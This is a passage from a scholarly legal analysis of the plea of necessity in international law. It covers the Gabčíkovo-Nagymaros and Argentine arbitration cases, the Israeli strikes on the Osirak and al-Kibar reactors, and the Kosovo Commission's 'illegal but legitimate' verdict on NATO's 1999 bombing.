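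A plea that meets all these conditions still has only a limited effect. Under Article 27 the obligation resumes as soon as the peril ends, and partly resumes if the peril partly ends. The article also leaves open whether the acting state must compensate others for material loss. The Commission reasoned that a state could otherwise defend its own interests at an innocent third country's expense. In the 1967 case, Britain, the acting state, sought compensation itself by suing the tanker's owners, who eventually paid £3 million, which Britain and France shared.

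### Hungary's abandoned dam

The leading judgment on the plea of necessity concerns a dam project on the Danube. In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a linked system of dams and locks at Gabčíkovo in Slovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned the project, fearing damage to wetlands, groundwater and the riverside wells that supplied much of Budapest's drinking water. In October 1992 Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory.

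In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, decided in September 1997, the International Court accepted that Hungary's concern for its environment related to an essential interest, but rejected its plea of necessity. The dangers were too uncertain, and Hungary could have met them by other means, such as treating the water or adding gravel to the riverbed below the dam, even if these were expensive. Hungary had also "helped, by act or omission" to create the situation. It had signed the treaty, asked to slow the work down in 1983, and agreed to speed it up only three months before it stopped. The judges held that Czechoslovakia had also acted unlawfully by diverting the river on its own.

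In its most quoted passage, the Court said that a peril "appearing in the long term" could still count as imminent once it was established that its realization, however distant, was "certain and inevitable". This departs from Webster's formula of 1841, which required a necessity leaving "no moment for deliberation". On the Court's approach, a state whose aquifer will certainly turn saline in thirty years may not have to wait until the damage is close before it acts.

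But the Court relaxed the timing only for dangers that can be proved, and the passage does not let a state invoke an unlikely danger because the harm would be severe. A disaster with a one-in-five chance of happening is neither certain nor inevitable, however severe it would be. The Commission is somewhat more lenient in its commentary, where it says that a measure of uncertainty need not defeat the plea. The two positions can perhaps be reconciled if a state must prove that the danger is real but not every detail of how it will unfold. Hungary could not prove even that the danger was real. It had serious questions about the dam, but scientists were still studying them.

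### Two answers to the same crisis

Argentina's economic collapse was a much harder test of the plea. When the government privatized the gas industry in the 1990s, it promised investors tariffs calculated in US dollars and adjusted for American inflation. In December 2001 it froze bank deposits, dozens of people died in riots, and the country went through five presidents in about two weeks. In January 2002 the government ended the peso's one-to-one link with the dollar and converted the tariffs into pesos. The peso lost more than two-thirds of its value within months.

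CMS and LG&E, two American energy companies with stakes in Argentine gas businesses, brought arbitration claims against Argentina under the same investment treaty, and Argentina pleaded necessity in both cases. The CMS tribunal rejected the plea in May 2005 and awarded the company about $133 million. It found that the crisis was severe but fell short of total economic and social collapse, that Argentina had other options, and that Argentina's own policies had contributed significantly to the crisis. In October 2006 the LG&E tribunal excused Argentina for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 and held that the investors had to bear their losses from those months. The Brazilian jurist Francisco Rezek sat on both tribunals.

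The tribunals disagreed partly about what "only way" means. The CMS tribunal took the Commission's commentary literally. A government in a financial crisis could hardly ever meet that standard, because economists can nearly always name another policy. The LG&E tribunal reasoned that Argentina might have drafted its recovery plan in several ways, but that it needed some across-the-board response. This reasoning better reflects how governments act in a crisis, though it comes close to excusing any one of several measures because the state had to do something.

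The tribunals also differed on whether Argentina had contributed to its crisis. The CMS tribunal looked at a decade of economic policy and blamed Argentina for much of the crisis. The LG&E tribunal said the investors had not proved that Argentina had contributed, which moved the burden of proof from the government to the investors. Most national crises have both foreign and domestic causes, so a tribunal's choice of which side bears the burden of proof can decide the case.

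The treaty had an emergency clause, which allowed measures "necessary" for public order or for a party's essential security interests. The LG&E tribunal relied mainly on this clause and used Article 25 as support. The CMS tribunal treated the two as nearly the same test. In 2007 a committee reviewing the CMS award called that treatment a manifest error of law, though it had no power to set the award aside on that ground. It explained that there is no breach if the treaty clause applies, whereas Article 25 matters only after a breach.

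Sloane worries that when a treaty of this sort already sets out what a state may do in an emergency, Article 25 may give the state "two bites at the apple" by letting it fail the test the parties negotiated and then try a general one. The CMS award shows that Article 25 can also hurt the state, since Argentina may have lost the benefit of a more lenient treaty clause because arbitrators read Article 25's stricter test into it.

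### Can necessity excuse force?

The *Torrey Canyon* bombing is a weak precedent for a government that wants to bomb another country and plead necessity. Britain bombed a wreck with nobody aboard, and no one treated the raid as an attack on Liberia, the ship's flag state. The rule at stake was a flag state's authority over its ships.

The 2001 articles and their commentary present two obstacles to such a plea. Under Article 26, no defence in the chapter can preclude the wrongfulness of an act that breaches a peremptory norm, and the International Law Commission counts the prohibition of aggression among those norms. If only the prohibition of aggression is peremptory, rather than all of Article 2(4), Article 26 might not apply to a small raid. But the commentary adds that the plea is not meant to cover conduct that other rules already regulate, and gives the use of force as an example. The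 UN Charter sets out when an emergency permits force, through self-defence and Security Council authorization. The commentary leaves open whether humanitarian intervention without that authorization may be lawful, but any permission for it would have to be found in the rules on force, not in Article 25.

Belgium has pleaded necessity twice. It first did so for its military intervention in the Congo in 1960, though the Security Council did not discuss the case in those terms. In May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, Yugoslavia asked the International Court to order Belgium and other NATO members to stop. Belgium mainly argued that the campaign was compatible with Article 2(4) because it was not directed against Yugoslavia's territory or independence. In the alternative, its counsel pleaded necessity, arguing that a state may break a binding rule to save higher values from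 grave and imminent peril. He said these values included the right to life and the ban on torture, which he described as peremptory themselves.

This was an ingenious answer to the problem of peremptory norms, because it set one against another. But the ban on torture, which obliged Yugoslavia not to torture people, did not oblige Belgium to bomb Yugoslavia. Belgium could have respected both norms by not bombing, however terrible the consequences for the people of Kosovo. The Court never ruled on the argument, because it found that it lacked jurisdiction both when it declined to order a halt to the bombing in June 1999 and when it dismissed the case in 2004.

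Vidmar makes a more modest case, since he treats necessity only as an excuse. He relies on James Crawford, who oversaw the final drafting of the articles and wrote that a successful plea of necessity precludes responsibility rather than wrongfulness. This view also has some basis in the International Law Commission's records, which trace the chapter on defences partly to a list of "excuses" that an earlier member, Gerald Fitzmaurice, drew up for the law of treaties. Vidmar also points out that the commentary extends the plea to dangers facing the international community as a whole, which could include an approaching genocide.

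Treating the plea as an excuse would protect the ban on force better than Belgium's argument would, but it does not remove the obstacles in the articles. Under the commentary to Article 26, a defence can neither justify nor *excuse* the breach of a peremptory norm, so calling the plea an excuse helps only if the force in question does not breach such a norm. Vidmar's theory is best understood as a proposal for how states should judge such cases, supported by what he sees as their practice, rather than as a reading of the Commission's rules.

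Sloane is concerned about who would judge claims of necessity. National legal systems can safely allow a necessity defence because legislatures can define it and courts can reject bad claims, but international law has no reliable equivalent of these institutions. He would replace the old idea that a state may do whatever its survival requires with an open weighing of the interests at stake, guided by human dignity and welfare. Governments would then give better reasons for their actions, but no one would gain the power to reject those reasons.

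The Commission's "classic case" of abuse is Germany's occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium in August 1914. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, told the Reichstag that necessity knows no law. He also admitted that the invasion of Belgium was a wrong and promised to make it good once Germany had reached its military goal. Later theories of emergency action would require both the admission and the offer of compensation. No court was in a position to rule on the plea during the invasion, but it would have failed under Article 25, because the invasion destroyed Belgium's most essential interests and Germany had done much to bring on the war it cited as its emergency.

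## The strikes on the Osirak and al-Kibar reactors

The plea of necessity is of little use to a government that wants to bomb a rival's weapons programme, because the International Law Commission leaves the use of force to other rules. The government can instead claim self-defence or give no legal reason, and Israel has done both. In June 1981 it bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, announced the raid the next day and claimed self-defence. In September 2007 it bombed the al-Kibar reactor in Syria, which it did not admit until 2018. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike on Iraq but never voted on the one in Syria.

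Both strikes were preventive rather than anticipatory, since neither reactor had started operating. With a working reactor, Iraq or Syria would still have had to irradiate uranium to create plutonium, separate the plutonium chemically, and design and build a bomb.

### Osirak, June 1981

Iraq had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), so it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had accepted inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The political scientist Dan Reiter reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. In 1975 France agreed instead to supply Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor that used ordinary water and was much less efficient at producing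 plutonium.

Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said publicly that September that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Israel therefore had good reason to suspect his intentions, but the evidence about the reactor was weaker. The scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq wanted the know-how from Osirak in case it later acquired a better reactor that nobody inspected, and did not mean to make plutonium for bombs at Osirak itself.

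On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in under two minutes. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, they killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs", and he spoke of another Holocaust. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* records that Israel justified the raid as anticipatory self-defence. Commentators use the name "Begin Doctrine" for the underlying policy that Israel may stop enemies in its region from acquiring nuclear weapons.

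Israel also argued that it could not wait, because bombing a running reactor would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the ruins in 1982, disputed this. Israel's reasoning would allow a state to strike when its last good opportunity is about to pass, even if no attack on it is near. This differs greatly from the *Caroline* formula and could justify striking years before the other side has a weapon or a plan to use one.

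Iraq complained to the Security Council the day after the raid. The Council discussed it at nine meetings and on 19 June adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which "strongly condemns" the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The UN Security Council record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted for it. The resolution notes that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, that the IAEA had found them satisfactory, and that Israel had not joined the NPT. It calls the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards regime, declares Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress", and asks Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection, but it imposes no sanctions.

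The United States voted for the resolution on narrow grounds. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, told the Council that her government found a violation only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On that view, a similar strike might be lawful once diplomacy had failed. The resolution does not rule this out, because it condemns one attack without stating what would have made it lawful.

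Other UN bodies went further. On 12 June the IAEA's board adopted its own resolution on the attack, and in September the agency's member states suspended technical assistance to Israel. In November the General Assembly condemned the raid as a "premeditated and unprecedented act of aggression" by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions and only the United States and Israel against.

### Al-Kibar, September 2007

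Syria had also joined the NPT, but it told nobody about al-Kibar, a site in the eastern desert that the IAEA calls Dair Alzour. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), construction began in 2001 and was nearly complete by 2007. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September that year, and the Syrians had cleared and levelled the site by the end of October.

The IAEA could visit only once, in June 2008. Its inspectors then worked from soil samples, satellite pictures, photographs supplied by governments and a radar image taken soon after the raid. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reports that the building's dimensions matched those of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. Its pumps could have cooled a reactor of that size, whereas the missile facility that Syria claimed to have lost would not have needed them. The samples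 contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from the Israeli missiles, which the agency thought improbable. It concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it.

The agency made no finding that the reactor was for weapons. Its design suggested that it was, since the informants who first reported the site alleged that it could not generate electricity, and gas-graphite reactors are good at producing plutonium. But a weapons programme also needs a plant to separate the plutonium, and nobody had located one. President George W. Bush recalled in his memoirs that US intelligence had high confidence that Syria had a reactor but, for this reason, low confidence that it had a weapons programme. The evidence was nearly the opposite of that in Iraq, whose leader had announced his ambition but bought an unsuitable reactor that was under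 inspection. Syria had said nothing and secretly built a suitable one.

Casualties at al-Kibar remain uncertain. Noon Post, an Arab news site, repeats a report that ten North Korean and Syrian scientists died, but no official source has confirmed it. Syria told the UN that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions without hurting anyone or damaging anything.

Israel and almost everyone else stayed silent about the al-Kibar strike. North Korea protested, but Arab governments hardly did. The United States published photographs of the reactor in April 2008, and the Security Council still held no debate. The main formal consequence was for Syria. In June 2011, Nuclear Engineering International reports, the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council for breaching its safeguards agreement. The vote was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, and the Council took no action. The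 agency's head, Yukiya Amano, did criticize the bombing, telling the board, according to Arab News, that "rather than force being used, the case should have been reported to the IAEA".

### Why the reactions differed

Lawyers tend to explain the lack of outcry in 2007 by secrecy. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* attributes it to concealment by both governments. Israel made no legal claim in 2007 for other governments to answer, whereas in 1981 it had asserted a right that other states might also claim, and governments that rejected that right had to say so. Secrecy explains the first few months well, but it is less convincing after April 2008, when the American photographs had made the facts public. Israel's admission in 2018 also changed little, although by then Syria was in a civil war and few governments wanted to defend a reactor that Syria still denied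 having built.

Syria's silence probably mattered more than Israeli secrecy. Iraq demanded a hearing and got one within days. Syria could not ask for compensation without saying what it had lost, which would have invited questions about why it had hidden a reactor. Other governments rarely press a complaint that the victim does not want to make. Israeli secrecy does not explain the lack of protest after 2008, but Syria's silence does, since Syria kept claiming that the building was for missiles.

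Osirak was under inspection and al-Kibar was undeclared, which also helped to keep other states quiet about the second strike, though mostly later. Resolution 487 relies heavily on Iraq's cooperation with inspectors, and Syria had no such record. But the IAEA did not reach its conclusion about al-Kibar until 2011, so this difference cannot have much influenced governments that knew little in September 2007. A failure to declare a reactor also does not entitle a neighbour to bomb it. Inspections do not seem to have been decisive either, since the Council did not condemn Iran when its aircraft slightly damaged the safeguarded Osirak reactor in September 1980. Iraq had invaded Iran days earlier, so Iran could rely on ordinary self-defence and did not need a new right.

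Some observers think opinion about preventive force shifted after the September 2001 attacks on the United States. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, finds that views on when a state may act in self-defence are still changing, particularly where terrorists or weapons of mass destruction are involved.

But the evidence for a shift in 2007 is thin. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 states, had denounced preventive strikes as recently as 2005. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb al-Kibar, and wrote in his memoirs, quoted by Fuhrmann, that an attack "with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback". Israel's own strike did not create such blowback, but Bush's worry shows that the old rule still mattered in Washington.

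Regional politics best explains the silence of Arab governments in 2007. In 1981 Iraq was a leading Arab state fighting Iran, and most of its neighbours supported it. By 2007 Syria was Iran's closest Arab ally and on poor terms with Saudi Arabia and Egypt, which did not want Syria to have a nuclear bomb. But the two cases differ in so many ways that nobody can measure how much each difference contributed to the reaction.

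### Whether silence counts as acceptance

If states' silence about the strike on al-Kibar amounted to acceptance, the strike might be the start of a customary right to destroy secret reactors. According to the International Law Commission, a failure to react over time may be evidence that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

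Elena Chachko, an Israeli legal scholar, suggested in 2018 that the muted response might show some willingness to accept preventive strikes in extreme circumstances. The reactor was secret, close to Israel and in a hostile state, which made the "last opportunity" argument more plausible than in 1981. Kevin Jon Heller replied in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018) that Israel had still offered no legal justification, so other states had nothing to accept or reject. He relied on the International Court's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, in which the judges refused to attribute legal views to states that had not put them forward themselves.

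Chachko answered that the Commission's test does not require the acting state to make a legal claim. The Commission's commentary says that a reaction may be called for when a practice affects the interests of the state that stays silent, and an air raid on a reactor could qualify. She pointed out that Heller, too, was guessing when he said the Non-Aligned states had kept quiet only because Israel had claimed no right.

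Heller has the better argument, mainly because silence does not show which rule states are supposed to have accepted. They might have accepted a right to bomb undeclared reactors, reactors in hostile states, or any reactor near the border. They might equally have accepted no right at all, if they thought the raid unlawful but were glad of the result. A reader also pointed out in a reply on Opinio Juris that the Non-Aligned Movement condemned the strike in 2012 as "a flagrant violation of the UN Charter". The condemnation came five years after the strike, but it makes any claim of general acceptance hard to sustain.

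Heller's standard would also discount the silence over the *Torrey Canyon*, which Britain had bombed without offering a legal defence.

The 1981 strike is much better evidence than the 2007 strike of what states thought the law was, because Israel made a legal claim and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The Lieber Institute finds no appreciable support in either case for a new right to use force against weapons programmes.

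### Whether the strikes delayed a bomb

Supporters of the 1981 raid point out that France never rebuilt Osirak and that Iraq had no bomb when an American-led coalition attacked it in 1991. In what Reiter considers the best-argued defence of the raid, Jeremy Tamsett says that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, has claimed that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its programme.

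Reiter tested the case for the raid against technical estimates and the accounts of four former Iraqi nuclear scientists, including Khidhir Hamza, whose accuracy is disputed. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA thought Osirak could make about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8, while Tamsett assumed 25. Iraq would have needed five years to make enough for a bomb at the CIA's estimated rate, but under eight months at the Israelis'.

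Iraq would also have needed to avoid detection. Reiter reports that diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods, at a site where French technicians worked every day. The extra fuel consumption would have alerted France, which could then have cut off the supply. He concludes that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency would probably have stopped the diversion. This is somewhat less certain than he suggests, because Iraq later hid a large enrichment programme from the same agency. But hiding a separate plant is easier than misusing a reactor where foreign technicians work.

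After the raid, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and put him to work on a secret weapons programme. According to Reiter, Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and plans for a thousand more. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq could have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

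Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist", whereas Reiter thinks it enlarged an existing one. She calls the effects mixed because she also found that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade after the raid, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability.

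The evidence that the raid backfired is fairly strong, though not conclusive. Saddam was also fighting Iran until 1988 and might have started a secret programme even without the raid. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed finally stopped the programme, but Israel could not have counted on them in 1981. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* treats the raid as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a militarily successful strike leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

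*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) offers the broadest comparison, covering 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime strikes did worse, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The peacetime result rests on only two strikes, Osirak and al-Kibar, as *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) acknowledges. Both targets had concentrated their work in one place, and Iraq's main foreign supplier withdrew after the strike.

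The al-Kibar strike looks more successful than the Osirak strike, since there is no public evidence that Syria tried to rebuild. This fits Braut-Hegghammer's suggestion in the Belfer Center brief that states at an early stage may give up after an attack, while states that can already produce their own nuclear fuel may speed up their programs. But the Syrian civil war began less than four years after the raid and would have disrupted any attempt to start again.

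Kreps and Fuhrmann also identify a conflict between what works and what the law allows. The strikes that delayed a programme came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, when the legal case for force is weakest. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a study of attacks that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000, they found that fear of condemnation had no clear deterrent effect overall. However, India dropped plans to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its officials expected international condemnation.

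An early strike also makes it harder for others to check whether the attacker was right. At al-Kibar, the bombing and the Syrian clean-up destroyed much of the evidence, and the IAEA took almost four years to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor.

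## Kosovo in 1999 and the verdict "illegal but legitimate"

Israel bombed the two reactors for its own security. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, its member governments said they were acting largely on behalf of Kosovo's ethnic Albanians. Yugoslavia had not attacked any NATO member, and the Security Council had not authorized the bombing. In *The Kosovo Report* (2000), the Independent International Commission on Kosovo called the campaign "illegal but legitimate".

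### From repression to war

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with an Albanian majority. By the late 1990s, only Serbia and Montenegro remained in Yugoslavia. The Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević ended Kosovo's autonomy in 1989, and Serbian officials dismissed Albanian teachers and expelled Albanian students from the university. In response, Albanians set up their own schools and other institutions. Foreign governments praised this non-violent movement but did little to help it. According to the Kosovo Commission, a US official said in November 1997 that the United States could not support civil society in Kosovo because that would lead to secession.

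The Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, left Kosovo out, and many Albanians concluded that only violence would bring help from abroad. A guerrilla group, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), stepped up its attacks on Serbian police. In March 1998 police shelled the homes of a local KLA leader's family at Prekaz and killed 58 people. The fighting then spread.

*The Kosovo Crisis*, by Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, traces the diplomacy that followed. In September 1998 the Security Council found a threat to the peace, demanded a ceasefire and told Yugoslavia to withdraw the units it was using against civilians. NATO then threatened air strikes. In October Milošević agreed to pull forces back and admit unarmed international monitors, and the Council endorsed the deal. Violence fell for a while, but the KLA moved into positions that Serbian troops had left, and Yugoslav forces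 returned in strength. On 15 January 1999 they killed 45 people in the village of Račak.

The United States, Russia and four western European powers called both sides to talks at Rambouillet, near Paris, in February. The proposed agreement would have given Kosovo autonomy within Yugoslavia, with a NATO-led force to keep the peace. The Kosovo Albanians signed in March and Yugoslavia refused. Critics of the talks point to an annex that would have let NATO troops move freely throughout Yugoslavia, though the extent of its influence on the refusal is disputed. The monitors withdrew, and on 24 March NATO began bombing.

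### A veto that Russia never had to cast

NATO governments did not ask the Security Council to vote on the campaign because they expected, with good reason, that Russia, and probably China, would veto it. They did not take the matter to the General Assembly under the *Uniting for peace* procedure either. The Kosovo Commission said the main reason NATO acted without a mandate was Russia's "rigid commitment to veto any enforcement action".

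NATO never advanced a full legal argument, as Franchini and Tzanakopoulos show. Its secretary-general, Javier Solana, spoke of "a moral duty". His successor, Lord Robertson, later listed the factors the allies had considered, including Yugoslavia's breaches of Council resolutions, the risk of a humanitarian catastrophe, the threat to the region, and the unlikelihood that the Council would pass another resolution soon. The allies decided that together these gave them "a sufficient legal basis". The last factor is strange, because it makes the lack of a resolution a reason to use force. Individual members offered their own arguments, including Belgium's plea of necessity.

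On 26 March Russia, with Belarus and India, proposed a resolution that called the bombing a "flagrant violation" of the ban on force. The Security Council rejected it by 12 votes to 3, and only China and Namibia voted with Russia. Five of the twelve states that voted against it were NATO members, but the other seven included Brazil, Malaysia and Gabon.

This vote is better evidence of acceptance than the silence after al-Kibar, because governments had to take a position in public. But rejecting the draft did not authorize the bombing. A government might also have voted against the draft because it did not want to help Milošević, whatever it thought of the law. And because the United States, Britain and France could veto the draft, the other members knew that their votes would not stop the bombing.

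Several NATO governments had expected the campaign to last a few days. After four weeks with little success, NATO extended its attacks to industry and infrastructure in Serbia itself. On 3 June Milošević accepted a peace plan that Russian and European Union envoys had brought to Belgrade, and NATO stopped bombing on 10 June. The same day the Council adopted Resolution 1244, which authorized an international military force in Kosovo and put the province under UN administration. This gave the outcome a legal basis, but the Council did not rule on whether the war had been lawful.

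### The deaths and expulsions

The Kosovo Commission estimated the harm in Kosovo before and after the bombing began.

| | February 1998 to March 1999 | 24 March to 19 June 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Killings | About 1,000 civilians up to September 1998; an unknown but smaller number after that | About 10,000 people, the vast majority of them Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces |
| People forced from their homes | More than 400,000, about half of whom stayed inside Kosovo | About 863,000 who left Kosovo and 590,000 who stayed inside it |

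In the second period, about 1.45 million of Kosovo's roughly two million people lost their homes in under three months. NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians in documented cases.

Because the worst violence came after 24 March, critics argue that the bombing brought on the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The Commission partly rejected this. It found that the army, police and paramilitaries had coordinated the expulsions and organized the transport, which suggests a deliberate policy. In its view NATO did not provoke the attacks, but the bombing "created an environment that made such an operation feasible". A 2009 judgment by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which convicted five senior officials over the expulsions, supports this reading. The judges rejected the defence that most people had fled from the bombs, and found that the leadership had used the bombing as an opportunity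 it had prepared for.

These findings put the blame for the killings on the people who carried them out. They do not fully answer the criticism of NATO, because a government that chooses to bomb has to consider how its enemy is likely to respond. The Commission wrote that NATO had underestimated the "obvious risk" of an attack on the Albanians. The monitors, whose presence had reduced civilian suffering, left partly because the bombing was about to start. NATO also gave the UN refugee agency no warning of a possible exodus. No one knows what would have happened without the bombing. Milošević might have expelled as many people more slowly, or continued the smaller war of 1998.

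### Who sat on the Commission

Sweden's prime minister, Göran Persson, announced the inquiry in August 1999 because he thought nobody was analysing the war independently. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan endorsed the idea, but neither the UN nor any government appointed the Commission as an official body. Persson invited Richard Goldstone, a South African judge and former chief prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal, and Carl Tham, head of the Olof Palme International Center in Stockholm, to lead it. They chose the other eleven members, including the American international lawyers Richard Falk and Martha Minow, the Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff, the Palestinian politician Hanan Ashrawi and the Russian diplomat Oleg Grinevsky. Seven of the thirteen came from NATO countries and none from Yugoslavia.

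*Whither Kosovo?*, an article in the journal *Global Governance*, records that the members wrote their own terms of reference. They set out to examine the origins of the war, the diplomacy, NATO's decision to intervene and the options available to governments. They also planned to assess whether existing law and institutions were adequate for similar crises.

Two of the governments the Kosovo Commission approached refused to cooperate. The United States would help only if the Commission confined itself to Yugoslav abuses, and Yugoslavia accused Goldstone of anti-Serb bias. The members therefore relied entirely on public documents. They could not have known, for example, what NATO's intelligence services had predicted about expulsions, which matters a great deal for judging the decision to bomb. Even so, no comparable body had examined the Cuban quarantine or the reactor strikes. Unlike the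 public in Oren Gross's model, the Commission could not punish anyone, but it at least gave people outside the NATO countries a reasoned judgment to discuss.

### How the Commission reached its verdict

The intervention was found illegal simply because NATO had used force without the Security Council's prior approval. The Council had made demands of Yugoslavia and warned of "additional measures", but it had reserved any decision on such measures for itself.

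The Kosovo Commission nonetheless considered the campaign justified because NATO had exhausted every diplomatic avenue and the war had freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of Serbian oppression. It used "legitimate" in the moral sense. Neither reason depends on how other states reacted, so the vote of 26 March played no part in the verdict as the report's summary states it.

The first reason, that diplomacy had been exhausted, is hard to square with the Commission's own account of that diplomacy as confused and full of mixed signals. The Commission thought the best chance of a settlement had come before 1998, when governments knew about the danger and neglected it. By March 1999 there may have been no diplomatic options left, but the same governments were partly to blame. Under Article 25, this would count against a state pleading necessity, but the Commission did not hold it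 against NATO. That is defensible in one respect, since it would be harsh to leave Kosovo's Albanians unprotected because foreign ministries had been negligent. But the negligence does weaken the claim that NATO had tried everything.

The Commission called the June settlement closely modelled on the Rambouillet draft, but the force that entered Kosovo had a UN mandate and no right to move freely through the rest of Yugoslavia, and Russia had helped to negotiate the terms. Perhaps, then, Milošević would have accepted similar terms in March. More probably, he accepted them in June because of eleven weeks of bombing and the loss of Russian support. The Commission thought the two sides' minimum demands were irreconcilable and doubted that diplomacy could have settled Kosovo's future.

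The Commission also criticized the way NATO negotiated. The Charter bans threats of force as well as force itself, so NATO was already in breach when it threatened air strikes in 1998. The threat worked that October, and the Council endorsed the result. But a threat is credible only if the state making it is ready to carry it out. NATO therefore had a poor reason to start a war once Yugoslavia refused to sign at Rambouillet, because it would appear to have bluffed if it did not bomb.

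The Commission accepted that NATO had made substantial efforts to spare civilians during the bombing and that the available evidence did not support charges against individuals. It criticized the use of cluster bombs, the environmental damage from depleted uranium and burning chemical plants, and the attack on Serbia's state television. It wanted a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions that would hold forces intervening on humanitarian grounds to stricter standards than the ordinary laws of war.

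It judged the war both a success and a failure. Yugoslav forces left Kosovo and the refugees could return, but NATO failed in its stated aim of preventing massive ethnic cleansing. Afterwards, more than half of Kosovo's Serbs left or were driven out, despite the presence of some 40,000 foreign soldiers.

### Judging by results

The Commission's second reason was that the war freed Kosovo's Albanians, but nobody could have known on 24 March 1999 that it would. If an illegal war is legitimate only when it succeeds, a government has to act before it can find out whether it is entitled to. That uncertainty may deter careless interventions, as Gross hoped. But under a test based on results, a reckless war that happened to turn out well would be legitimate, and a careful one that failed through bad luck would not.

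The Kosovo Commission included a better test among the principles it proposed for later cases. An intervention must have a reasonable chance of ending the catastrophe, which a government can at least try to assess beforehand. NATO's decision looks weaker by this standard. The allies planned a short campaign because they believed Milošević would quickly sign, and the Commission called that belief "a major mistake". They also had no troops in Kosovo to protect anyone while they waited. Most of the killings and expulsions happened during the extra time the campaign took, which weakens any reply NATO could make that it was right about the final outcome and wrong only about how long it would take.

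### Whether the verdict excuses one act or sets a standard

If the Commission had merely excused NATO, the next government to intervene without authorization would have had to make its own case from the beginning. Some features of Kosovo would have supported such a narrow verdict. The Security Council had already found a threat to the peace and made demands that Yugoslavia ignored, and all nineteen NATO members had agreed to act. But the Commission cited none of these facts in justifying its verdict. Its two reasons were that diplomacy had failed and that the intervention had freed an oppressed people, and any government can make similar claims for its own intervention.

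The Commission proposed a set of principles as a standard for guiding future interventions and assessing the claims of governments that carried them out. It concluded that Kosovo showed "the need to close the gap between legality and legitimacy", and it hoped that the UN General Assembly would adopt the principles as a declaration. States would then adapt the Charter to the declaration, either by formal amendment or through the Security Council's decisions in individual cases. After that change, an intervention that met the principles would have been lawful rather than "illegal but legitimate".

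The reform depended on the states whose vetoes had created the gap. An amendment to the Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so Russia or China could block it. Either could also veto a more permissive approach in individual cases. Neither could veto a General Assembly declaration, but it would not be binding, and many states were unlikely to vote for it. The Commission acknowledged that formerly colonized countries feared Western intervention and felt vulnerable when NATO claimed a right to bypass the Council.

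Nelson Mandela addressed the Commission's final seminar in Johannesburg in August 2000. He recalled that few states had endorsed Annan's appeal to the General Assembly a year earlier to support UN intervention against gross violations of human rights, and he thought their wariness understandable. He also complained that while NATO prepared to act in Kosovo, the outside world had largely abandoned Sierra Leone, where Nigerian troops went in without the weapons, money and intelligence that Western governments had promised them.

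## Did Kosovo create an exception to the ban on force?

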